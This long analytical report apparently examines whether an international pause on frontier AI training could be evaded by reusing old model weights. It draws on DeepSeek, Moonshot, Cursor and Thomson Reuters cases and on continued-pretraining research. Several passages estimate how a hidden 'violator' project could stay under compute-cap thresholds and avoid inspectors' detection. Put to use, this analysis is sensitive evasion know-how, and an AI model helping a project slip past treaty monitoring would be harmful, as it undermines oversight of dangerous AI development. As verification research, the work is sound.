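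index score = *a* + *b* × loss of the base model + *c* × release date

*c*, the yearly gain for models whose bases predict text equally well, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores overall rose by 13.3 points a year in the same era, so *c* was 52% of the overall rate (interval 35% to 75%). The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

One objection to OpenAI's chart is that it uses only code, while newer models train on more code than older ones did. Ivanov's result hardly changed when the test text was code, web pages or a mixture of other material. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models could change the result more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the machine.

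On this evidence, holding base models at a fixed loss would at most halve the pace of progress. This also gives a first, shaky guess at how fast a project could improve if it had to rely on old base models. The 6.9 points came from many companies that worked openly, had growing budgets and learned from each other's published results. A hidden project would have less of each advantage, so it might improve more slowly. On the other hand, Ivanov says that companies unable to lower the loss would put more effort into post-training and might get more out of it. Ivanov also questions how well the figure applies to closed companies like OpenAI.

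The equation compares different models with equally good bases rather than following one set of weights over time. Part of a later model's advantage may come from a better design or better training text that the loss does not reflect. Someone who kept an older checkpoint would not automatically get that part.

The rise from GPT-4o to o3 was more than three times as fast as Ivanov's 6.9 points a year, probably because it included the invention of reasoning models, whereas all 19 of Ivanov's models were already reasoning models. A company can turn a given base into a reasoning model only once, and any frontier model kept through a pause beginning now will already be one.

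### The methods came later than the weights

OpenAI had GPT-4o's weights in May 2024. Someone who stole them that month could not simply have turned them into o3, because the methods were not yet public. Over the following year, the unchanged weights became more valuable as researchers learned what else they could do with such a base model.

The same could happen during a pause if research on post-training continued, even in experiments too small for any compute cap to cover. If the agreement also stopped that research, a violator would have the methods already known when it began, and would have to use more compute on them or invent better ones in secret.

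Knowing a method is also not enough to use it well. Epoch AI gives two partial reasons why OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. The work requires testing, which is slower and more expensive on larger models, and good training tasks take time to collect. In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic got working later. If this is right, Anthropic, one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, needed about a year to catch up on a method that its main rival had already shown to work. A hidden project with fewer people should expect to need at least as long, unless it employs people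 who have done it before.

### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

Pretraining has begun to improve much faster after a long period of little change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra equals six and a half years of progress at the old pace, or eleven months at the new one.

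OpenAI already has an internal model with a loss of 0.732 on the same test.

The acceleration has several possible explanations, with different implications for old checkpoints. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026 with a new base model code-named Spud, and then applied two years of saved-up research in a few months. If so, much of the drop is a one-time catch-up. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admitted having only a small amount of test text.

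Anthropic's losses provide a partial check, since they come from different text. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 0.027 a year. From April to November 2026, they fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, where the last figure is for an unreleased model. So Anthropic's pretraining has sped up too, but by less than a factor of two. This fits gw's account, in which most of the sevenfold change is particular to OpenAI. Bigger training runs probably don't explain all of Anthropic's speedup, because most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each.

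Capability gains have not sped up in proportion to the decline in loss. 机器之心 reports that METR found no acceleration of that size in OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index. Post-training also still adds a good deal by itself. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's score rose by 4.7 points while the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score rose by a similar 4.8 points, although the loss fell further, to 0.237.

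The change makes a checkpoint's age more important to a would-be violator. In 2025, a base from the previous year was about as good a starting point as OpenAI could make without the expense of GPT-4.5. By the end of 2026, a project with only a GPT-4o-era base would lack most of the recent improvement in pretraining, and would have to train the old weights much further or start again. A project with the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 would start with that improvement.

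## DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2: successors trained from published weights

Outsiders can only guess from losses and release dates which of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models share weights. But two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish their models' weights and usually name the checkpoint a new model started from. DeepSeek also publishes much of what the training cost. Outsiders can therefore follow one set of pretrained weights through a year of upgrades, and see when each company stopped building on the old weights and pretrained a new model.

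### What V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are used for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

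The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the pretraining. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 2.9 × 10^24 with a different formula, so 3 × 10^24 is a fair round estimate.

Those figures cover only the final run, not the earlier research and trial runs that settled the design. The 5,000 hours of post-training are also low because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an early reasoning model from its R1 series, and V3's total excludes the compute used for that model.

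### R1

DeepSeek made R1 from V3's base model in early 2025. It first trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, which took 512 chips about 198 hours. It then had R1-Zero attempt thousands of problems several times each, kept the readable attempts with correct answers, and used V3 to tidy them into training examples. Training R1 took the same 512 chips about another 80 hours, so the two training runs together took less than two weeks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for writing examples and 41,000 for R1. The total of 147,000 is 5.5% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain V3.

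R1 improved on V3 much more at solving problems than at recalling facts. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, V3 solved 39.2% of the problems and R1 solved 79.8%. R1's rating on the programming contest site Codeforces was 2029, compared with V3's 1134. But on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the score only rose from 24.9% to 30.1%.

Someone who already had V3's base and wanted R1 would have saved 95% of the compute. This is close to the most favourable case in Epoch AI's example, where post-training still used a small share of the compute. The saving would be that large only if the person already knew the training method. DeepSeek first tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and the 147,000 GPU-hours counted for R1 don't include that work.

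### V3.1 and V3.2

According to DeepSeek's description of its next model, V3.1, the company started from the original V3 base rather than from R1. It trained the base on 839 billion more tokens of long documents, then repeated the post-training. V3.1 can answer directly or reason first. It was about level with an updated R1 on general knowledge and somewhat better at mathematics, but far better at working as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix bugs in real software, V3.1 scored 66.0% and the updated R1 scored 44.6%. DeepSeek attributes the improvement in agent work to post-training.

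So V3.1's weights did not include the results of R1's reinforcement learning. A violator might also do best to return to an older base model and repeat post-training, even when a stronger finished model is available. Skills can still pass from one model to the next through training examples. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used them to write examples for the final model. Models trained on those examples scored slightly below the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

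V3.1's long-text training used 839 billion tokens, 5.7% as many as V3's pretraining, but it probably took much more than 5.7% as much compute. Long texts take more compute per token because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. V3's original long-text training used about 126 billion tokens and 119,000 GPU-hours, or about five times as many GPU-hours per token as pretraining. It had two phases of about 63 billion tokens each, the first with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and the second with texts of up to 128,000. For V3.1, DeepSeek used 10 times as many tokens in the first phase and 3.3 times as many in the second.

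DeepSeek hasn't published how the 119,000 GPU-hours were divided between the two phases, but the first phase can't have taken fewer GPU-hours per token than ordinary pretraining, or more than the second phase, which used longer texts. If the chips were as efficient in training V3.1 as in training V3, these limits imply that V3.1's extra training took between 470,000 and 790,000 GPU-hours, or 18% to 30% of what V3's pretraining took.

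V3.2, released in December 2025, changed the attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. In V3, doubling the length of a text quadruples the work of comparing its tokens. V3.2 adds a small component, the "lightning indexer", that quickly scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about 1.6% of the tokens.

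*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek added this component to the last version of V3.1. For the first 2.1 billion tokens, DeepSeek froze the old weights and trained only the indexer to predict which tokens the existing attention relied on. It then turned on the selection and trained all the weights on another 943.7 billion tokens. The indexer could learn from the old model's attention, which made the change much easier than training a new attention mechanism from scratch.

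All this training made the model cheaper to run on long texts but not noticeably better. DeepSeek compared the old and new versions on standard benchmarks and in a public contest where users vote between anonymous answers, and found them about equal. The new version did slightly better in outside tests on long documents. The large gains in V3.2 came from post-training, on which DeepSeek spent more than 10% of what pretraining had cost. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5, and that a variant allowed to reason for longer reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both were built on weights from a pretraining run that was at least a year old.

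The table compares each step with V3's pretraining, which used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours. Where DeepSeek reports only token counts, the share of compute is an estimate.

| Step | Started from | New training | Share of V3's pretraining tokens | Share of V3's pretraining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, all stages | V3 base | 147,000 GPU-hours | – | 5.5% |
| V3.1, continued pretraining | V3 base | 839 billion tokens | 5.7% | 18–30% (estimate) |
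| V3.2, change of attention | V3.1 base | 946 billion tokens | 6.4% | At least 6% (estimate) |
| V3.2, post-training | V3.2 base | Not given in hours | – | Over 10% |
| V4-Flash, pretraining | Random weights | 32 trillion tokens | 216% | 76% (by FLOP) |
| V4-Pro, pretraining | Random weights | 33 trillion tokens | 223% | 295% (by FLOP) |

The 6% estimate for V3.2's change of attention is based on the assumption that selecting tokens reduced the compute per token to that of ordinary pretraining. The compute per token was probably higher, because the indexer still scores every earlier token.

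Each upgrade cost little compared with pretraining, but the combined cost was significant. Someone who had only V3's base and wanted V3.2 would have had to pay for the long-text training, the new attention and the post-training, which come to at least a third of V3's pretraining cost. Starting from the base would therefore have saved at most about 75% of the total cost, which is still a large share but less than the 95% for R1.

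These upgrades would also be hard to catch with a compute cap that counts only new training. By the rule of thumb, the extra tokens for V3.1 and V3.2 took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP each. The rule ignores the extra compute needed to train on long texts, but even several times that estimate would be below the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft by Scher and colleagues bans training. It would be well above the 10^22 FLOP at which their monitoring starts. V4-Flash and V4-Pro would both exceed the ban threshold.

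### Why V4 started again

In 2026, DeepSeek stopped building on V3's weights and pretrained two new models. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active per token, and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion active. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that they were trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens respectively, which works out to about 2.5 × 10^24 and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

One probable reason is the attention mechanism. DeepSeek wanted models that could routinely handle a million tokens, since agents and long chains of reasoning produce very long texts. In V3.2, the indexer selected from entries that V3's weights could already produce and read. V4 replaces those entries. Some of its layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and then select the most relevant entries, while others merge every 128 tokens and use all the resulting entries. V3 has no weights for this merging. With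 a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation as V3.2 to produce each new token, although it has more active parameters, and its stored record of the text takes 10% as much memory.

V4 also changed how information passes between layers. In most language models, each layer reads one running signal and adds its result to it. V4 carries four parallel signals and learns how to mix them between layers. It also has expert layers near the start, where V3 had ordinary dense ones, and most of its weights were trained with a different optimizer, Muon. Surgery like OpenAI's might have handled some of these changes one at a time. But the attention change in V3.2 was small by comparison, and the model still needed nearly a trillion tokens of training to recover its earlier performance.

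Size was probably the other reason. On a test of obscure facts similar to the one R1 barely improved on, V3.2's base model scored 28.3%, V4-Flash 30.1% and V4-Pro 55.2%. Flash and Pro have nearly the same design and training, so most of the difference must come from Pro's extra parameters, which give it more room to store facts. Post-training V3 for longer was unlikely to produce a similar gain. An old model would therefore be less useful to a violator who needed broad knowledge than to a violator who needed better reasoning.

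Even if DeepSeek had found a way to enlarge V3 into V4-Pro without losing anything, it would have saved at most the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pretrain V3, about a third of the compute that V4-Pro took.

V4-Flash is a stronger argument against relying on old weights, because training a better base model than V3's took less compute than training the original. About a year and a half after V3, DeepSeek trained V4-Flash from random initialization with about three-quarters of V3's pretraining compute. Its base model beats V3.2's on most benchmarks with less than half the parameters.

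For V4-Flash, DeepSeek still kept V3's tokenizer with a few additions, most of its data processing, its general mixture-of-experts design and its method of predicting several tokens at once. It also built the new training text on its earlier collection. A project with the same methods but without that collection would have found V4-Flash harder to match.

Starting again also exposed DeepSeek to training problems that V3's weights were already past. V3's run was so stable that DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, but V4's runs had repeated spikes in the loss. Going back to a checkpoint from before a spike helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the system that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make worse. It found that capping the extreme values helped. Assigning tokens using slightly older weights for a while after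 each spike also helped, but slowed training by about 20% during that time. DeepSeek writes that it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

DeepSeek changed the design again within months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 40 layers split into an encoder and a decoder, trained on both images and text from the start of pretraining. This model could hardly have reused V4-Flash's weights, even though its name suggests a small update like V3.1, which did reuse V3's. An inspector therefore could not tell from version numbers alone whether two models share weights.

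### Kimi K2.5: as much training again

Moonshot AI, by contrast, used about 97% as much compute to turn Kimi K2 into K2.5 as it had used to pretrain K2. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, which the company pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, close to V3. Moonshot then trained the weights on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images to make K2.5, which took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

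The main gain from K2.5's further training on 15 trillion tokens was the ability to work with images. Kimi's announcement also lists better coding and an "agent swarm", in which the model splits a job among up to 100 copies working in parallel. The company says the swarm can finish a job up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, though this ability may come more from post-training than from the 15 trillion tokens. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), training on text and images together improved performance on both. Moonshot also preferred mixing in a smaller proportion of images early to the more common method of adding them late.

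Starting from K2's weights saved Moonshot at most 51% of the compute needed to train K2.5 from scratch. That figure assumes a fresh model would have needed all 30.5 trillion tokens to match K2.5. A fresh run that included images from the beginning and used newer methods might have needed much less compute, as V4-Flash suggests.

DeepSeek rates V4-Pro as about equal to the leading open models, including Kimi K2.6, on public tests of agent work. If K2.6 was built on K2.5, as its name suggests, a model with older pretraining roughly matched a newer one that took much more compute to pretrain, at least on these tasks.

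Moonshot changed the design for K3 in the summer of 2026. Kimi (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It has a new attention mechanism and a new way of passing information between layers, the same two parts of the design that changed between V3 and V4. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, about 104 billion parameters are active for each token, more than three times as many as in K2. The same article ranks K3 fourth of 580 models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 57.1 points. The next open-weight model scored 51.1.

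*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's estimate that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. At that efficiency, training from scratch with K3's recipe could match the 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP that went into K2 and K2.5 using about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% as much.

### Cursor

DeepSeek and Moonshot were continuing their own work, with the original engineers, training text and records. A violator might have only the weights. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, was in roughly that position when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

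At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3, the pretraining behind K2.5 would take about 4.7 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $9.5 million to rent. Cursor downloaded the trained weights instead. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose among the available base models. Cursor tested each model's programming knowledge, its ability to track a program's changing state, and how well it predicted Cursor's private code, and also considered how fast it would run.

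Cursor then continued pretraining K2.5 on a large dataset of mostly code. Most of this training used texts of up to 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase at 256,000 and a brief one on examples of specific coding tasks. The loss on Cursor's private code kept falling throughout, so the weights could evidently still learn after two rounds of pretraining totalling more than 30 trillion tokens. Losing that ability is a worry with heavily trained models. K2.5 already had some coding ability, though, and an unfamiliar subject would have been a harder test.

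Cursor also trained its model without Moonshot's full training state. Moonshot had trained K2 with its own optimizer, MuonClip, while Cursor used AdamW, a version of Adam. MuonClip's running averages would therefore have been of little use to Cursor.

The continued pretraining seems to have been worth the money. Cursor tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, by training three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining and then giving each the same reinforcement learning. Versions with a lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. Three versions of one small model are weak evidence, but the result suggests that a violator with an old base model should spend part of its budget improving that model before starting reinforcement learning.

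Most of the engineering Cursor had to do itself was for reinforcement learning. It trained Composer 2 on programming problems in copies of the environment that its customers use, with the same tools. One group of machines generated attempts at the problems while another updated the weights. The first group loaded new weights even partway through an attempt, so that the weights it used were not too out of date. Cursor also trained the model to summarise its progress when a job became too long for its context window. When Composer 2 developed unwanted behaviours, such as leaving long trains of thought in code comments or using only the terminal, Cursor sometimes adjusted the rewards to discourage them.

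Some of these problems have published solutions that a hidden project could read. In a mixture-of-experts model, the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can send the same token to different experts, so the training corrects the wrong weights. Cursor fixed this by recording which experts each attempt used and making the training use the same ones. DeepSeek had described the same fix three months earlier in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, having found it crucial for keeping its own reinforcement learning stable.

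Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor considers these scores comparable to those of the best models at the time. Reinforcement learning raised both Composer 2's average success rate and its chance of solving a problem at least once in several tries. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model pick more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, only the average should have risen. Both rose, which suggests that reinforcement learning can teach an inherited base to solve problems that were previously out of its reach, at least in a field like programming where answers are easy to check.

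Cursor trained Composer 2 only for coding, so its success is weak evidence of how far an outsider could improve an old model at other tasks.

### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, is a less obvious candidate for training a large model than Cursor, a technology company with strong AI researchers. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters did it, based on an interview with its chief technology officer, Joel Hron.

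Thomson Reuters began with light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The models got better at the chosen tasks but worse at others. So the company took an open-weight model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and continued pretraining it on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text before several stages of post-training. Companies that continue a model's pretraining usually include some general text to preserve its other abilities.

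The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing. Hron estimates that the whole two-year effort cost roughly $40 million, including people and infrastructure, so the run was about 1% of the total. Arcee AI spent half that total on the Trinity Large project, which started from random weights. The two companies had different goals, and Thomson Reuters paid for two years of work rather than six months, but starting from existing weights doesn't guarantee a cheap project.

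Most of what Thomson Reuters brought to the work would be hard for a hidden project to copy quickly. It had about 30 scientists and engineers, some from a start-up it had bought for the purpose, and more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. It also had several trillion tokens of text, decades of careful labels for that text, and tests that could show when the model was improving at law but getting worse elsewhere. But none of its staff needed to have pretrained Qwen. A treaty that monitored only the few companies able to pretrain a frontier model would therefore miss many of the organisations able to improve one.

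The model now handles 5% to 10% of the AI work inside CoCounsel, the company's assistant for lawyers, mainly reading large sets of contracts. Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones do the rest. The model is useful but far from a replacement for frontier models. Lorica doesn't describe any results comparable to Composer 2's scores against the best general models.

Outside companies also benefit when others keep pretraining new models. C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses, has repeated its customisation over five generations as stronger open models appeared. Each time, it could start from a better model without paying to pretrain it. A pause would end the supply of new base models, so a violator who had gained all it could from post-training the last released weights would have to pay to pretrain the next one itself.

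## Experiments on continued pretraining: how much of the old training carries over

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Cursor all built better models by training old weights further, but none of them also trained the same successor from random weights, so any estimate of the compute they saved depends on a guess about how much that run would have needed. Researchers who work with smaller models can do both runs, or estimate the one they skip. Depending on the experiment, a unit of old compute seems to replace anywhere from 0.3% of a unit of new compute to about a full unit. Much of that range comes from researchers measuring different things.

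### Equivalent compute

In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to choose the learning rate and batch size (the amount of text between updates) for continued pretraining without expensive trial runs. The best settings depend on how far training has already gone, so they needed a way to express an existing checkpoint's progress on a new body of text.

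They first trained models of 100 million and 500 million parameters from random weights on the new text, and fitted a curve to the results:

loss = *L*₀ + *α* × *C*^(−*γ*)

Here *C* is compute, *L*₀ is the floor that the loss approaches, and *α* and *γ* set the height and steepness of the curve. They then measured the checkpoint's loss on the new text before any further training, and read the curve backwards:

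equivalent compute = (*α* / (starting loss − *L*₀))^(1/*γ*)

This estimates how much compute a fresh model would need to reach the checkpoint's starting loss on that text. Adding the compute planned for the new training gives a total, whose position on the curve determines the settings.

One of the two test cases was a model with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 6 trillion tokens. The new text was 55 billion tokens, 82% of it general web text and the rest mathematics and code. Training on it took 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 3.8 × 10^10 per token. At that rate, the original 6 trillion tokens took about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. But the checkpoint's starting loss of 2.08 corresponds to only 7.0 × 10^20 FLOP on the curve. By this measure, the 6 trillion tokens of old training were equivalent to 18 billion tokens of the new text, or 0.3%. For the other test case, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion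 active parameters, the same calculation gives about 2%.

If these calculations are right, starting from the 8-billion-parameter checkpoint saved 25% of the compute needed to reach the new training's final loss, and starting from the mixture-of-experts checkpoint saved 64%.

The 0.3% is a poor measure of the checkpoint's general worth, because it describes one body of text before the model has adapted to it. Part of the starting loss comes from an unfamiliar mix of topics and formats. A model with broad knowledge can adapt to that mix quickly, while a fresh model at the same loss still has to acquire the knowledge. After the new training, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 60% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The calculation puts that model's training at the equivalent of 73 billion tokens in total. A fresh model of its size would probably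 score little better than guessing after that much training on mostly web text.

The estimate is also fragile because the curve is almost flat near the floor, so a small error in the loss becomes a large error in compute. If *γ* were 0.1, shrinking the gap to the floor by 10% would nearly triple the equivalent compute. Zhou and colleagues also fitted the curve to models of at most 500 million parameters but applied it to one 16 times as large.

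The paper's own test barely distinguishes between crediting 0.3% of the original compute and crediting all of it. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.3 on a set of benchmarks with settings based on the equivalent compute (the 0.3% figure), 51.1 with settings that credited all of the original compute, and 50.4 with settings that ignored the original training. The experiment therefore supports treating a checkpoint as a model that is well into training and needs careful handling, but it provides very little evidence of how far into training the model is.

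### Two skills that old training made much cheaper

Old training looks far more valuable when the test is a skill instead of the loss on a particular text. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) compares two models of the same design. The first was a checkpoint of TinyLlama, a small open model with 1.1 billion parameters, that had trained on 1 trillion tokens of English and then continued pretraining on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese. The second started from random weights and trained on the same Portuguese text. The score covers 14 Portuguese tasks and is scaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

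| Starting point | New training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1 trillion tokens | None | 17.4 |
| TinyLlama, 1 trillion tokens | 1 trillion more tokens of English | 20.9 |
| TinyLlama, 1 trillion tokens | 120 billion tokens of Portuguese | 27.1 |
| Random weights | 120 billion tokens of Portuguese | 11.7 |
| Random weights | The same Portuguese text twice | 14.9 |

The English model did better on Portuguese tasks before training on any Portuguese than the fresh model did after two passes through all the text. This is understandable, since half of the tasks are translations of existing datasets, and many test general skills such as judging whether a film review is favourable. The fresh run used twice as much compute as the continued run and still fell far short, so the checkpoint saved more than half of the new compute. We can't tell how much more, because the fresh model never reached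 27.1 and might never have done so with only 120 billion tokens of Portuguese. A fairer comparison would have been with a model trained from scratch on English and Portuguese together.

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell et al., 2026) measured how a checkpoint's value grows during pretraining. In its task, a model reads a list of facts and rules about invented categories and has to give the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell the right path from a dead end. Training starts with a lookahead of 1, which increases by 1 each time the model gets 98% of recent examples right.

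Huang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from many points in pretraining. The table gives the compute, in units of 10^18 FLOP, that the 1.4-billion-parameter version needed to master each lookahead. They stopped the runs from these checkpoints at 500 units.

| Lookahead | Random weights | After 2 billion tokens | After 21 billion tokens | After 210 billion tokens |
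|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 10 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 636 | 83 | 43 | 7.3 |
| 24 | 1,640 | 259 | 203 | 28 |
| 32 | 4,410 | Not reached | Not reached | 67 |

At a lookahead of 24, the checkpoint with 210 billion tokens of pretraining needed about nine times less compute than the one with 2 billion, and 59 times less than random weights. Going from 2 billion to 21 billion tokens reduced the compute needed by only about a fifth, while going from 21 billion to 210 billion reduced it by a factor of seven. The finished Pythia model needed about as much compute as the 210-billion-token checkpoint at this lookahead and more at a lookahead of 48, so the last part of its pretraining seems to have added nothing for this task. Each starting point had only one run, so small differences could be due to chance.

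These figures leave out the compute used for pretraining. By the usual rule, training the Pythia model on 210 billion tokens took about 1,760 units. With that included, reaching a lookahead of 24 took slightly more compute than the run from random weights did, but reaching 32 took far less. A violator who already has the checkpoint needs only 28 units to reach 24, or 67 to reach 32.

Old weights may also raise the limit of what further training can achieve. Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the training progress of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and estimated that it could eventually reach a lookahead of about 324 starting from the released weights, but only 120 starting from random ones. If those estimates are right, training the randomly initialized model for longer in the same way would not close the gap.

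### Forgetting and the learning rate

A model that trains only on new text gets worse at the old text. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the earlier text into the new training. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TiC-LM*. They pretrained a model with 3 billion parameters on the earliest of 114 web snapshots from 2013 to 2024, then updated it on each of the others in turn. Without replay, the model lost much of what it had learned from older snapshots. Methods that penalised changes to the weights or the outputs did not prevent this well enough.

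The model nearly matched seven models that Li and colleagues trained from scratch, about one every two years, when each update included a fixed share of replayed data and had a lower peak learning rate than the one before. The updated model used 440 billion tokens in total, while the seven models together used 1.16 trillion, 2.6 times as many.

Few violators would want all seven models, and a developer who wanted only the 2024 one would have done better to train it from scratch. That took 220 billion tokens, half as many as the whole chain of updates. A developer who already had the updated model from twenty snapshots earlier would have needed only twenty more updates. At about 2.9 billion tokens each, those would take 58 billion, about a quarter of what training from scratch took. But these updates keep a model current, which is easier than making it much more capable.

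Replay needs the old training text, or something like it, and the right amount depends on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics, where old web pages stay useful, but hurt performance on PyTorch, a programming library that changes quickly. Giving every past snapshot an equal share of the training data worked badly after many updates because it left too little room for new text.

The learning rate is a separate problem. A finished checkpoint learns little unless its new owner raises the rate again, which *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) calls re-warming. But too high a rate does lasting damage. When Zhou and colleagues trained their mixture-of-experts model at five times the rate their method recommended, its average score fell from 57.9 to 50.8, and its score on school mathematics problems from 66.7 to 54.0.

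*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* deals with both problems by raising the learning rate, lowering it again over the new training, and replaying some old text. On average, the resulting models performed as well as models trained from scratch on the old and new text together. This held at 405 million and at 10 billion parameters, and for new text that was similar to the old as well as text that was very different.

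Forgetting and re-warming are therefore the best-tested of the obstacles. Continued training has also worked on far larger models, such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, though without a run from scratch for comparison.

A project's choice of training settings can matter as much as the amount of text it has. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of Meta's open model Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With another group's standard settings, its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24.3% to 30.6%. A smaller batch size raised it to 34.5%, and going over the text several times raised it to 35.8%. Averaging the predictions of eight such models gave 40.6%, slightly more than one model scored after training with the standard settings on 73 billion tokens. This method saves text more than compute,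 because a project must train eight models and run all eight for every answer. A hidden project with chips but little good text might find that trade-off acceptable.

### Models that learn less after long training

A more basic worry is that old weights are a bad place to start, even with the right learning rate and all the old data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) split a dataset into two random halves. They trained one network on the first half and then on everything, and another on everything from the start. The network that began with half the data did consistently worse on unseen examples, although both had trained on the same data by the end. Logistic regression, which has only one best solution, did not do significantly worse when trained in two stages.

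Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies all the old weights by a number below one and adds random noise. Shrinking keeps the pattern of the weights but makes them easier to change. Another approach treats the decline as a loss of plasticity, whose signs include growing weights and units that have stopped responding to any input. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Dohare and colleagues that continually resets a small fraction of the least useful units. Nobody has shown that a frontier language model needs such treatment or would benefit from it.

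For language models, the best measurements come from *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, which draws on more than 450 training runs. The researchers pretrained models on *D*₁ tokens, then trained them on *D*₂ further tokens of code or mathematics, or enlarged them and continued with general text. This formula fitted the results better than the alternatives they tried:

loss = *A* × *D*₁^(−*α*₁) × *D*₂^(−*α*₂ + *α*₃ log *D*₁) + *E*

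Apart from *D*₁ and *D*₂, the symbols are positive constants fitted to the data. The factor with *α*₁ means that a longer-trained base starts the new training with a lower loss. The term with *α*₃ works in the opposite direction, because each further token of new training lowers the loss by less as *D*₁ grows.

With enough new training, the slower improvement of more-trained bases should cancel their head start. The formula puts this point at *D*₂ = *e*^(*α*₁/*α*₃) tokens for every base, and beyond it the less-trained bases should do better. The researchers looked for this crossing by training a tiny enlarged model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation between runs hid any difference. Within the range they could measure clearly, more old training still helped, though its advantage shrank as new training increased.

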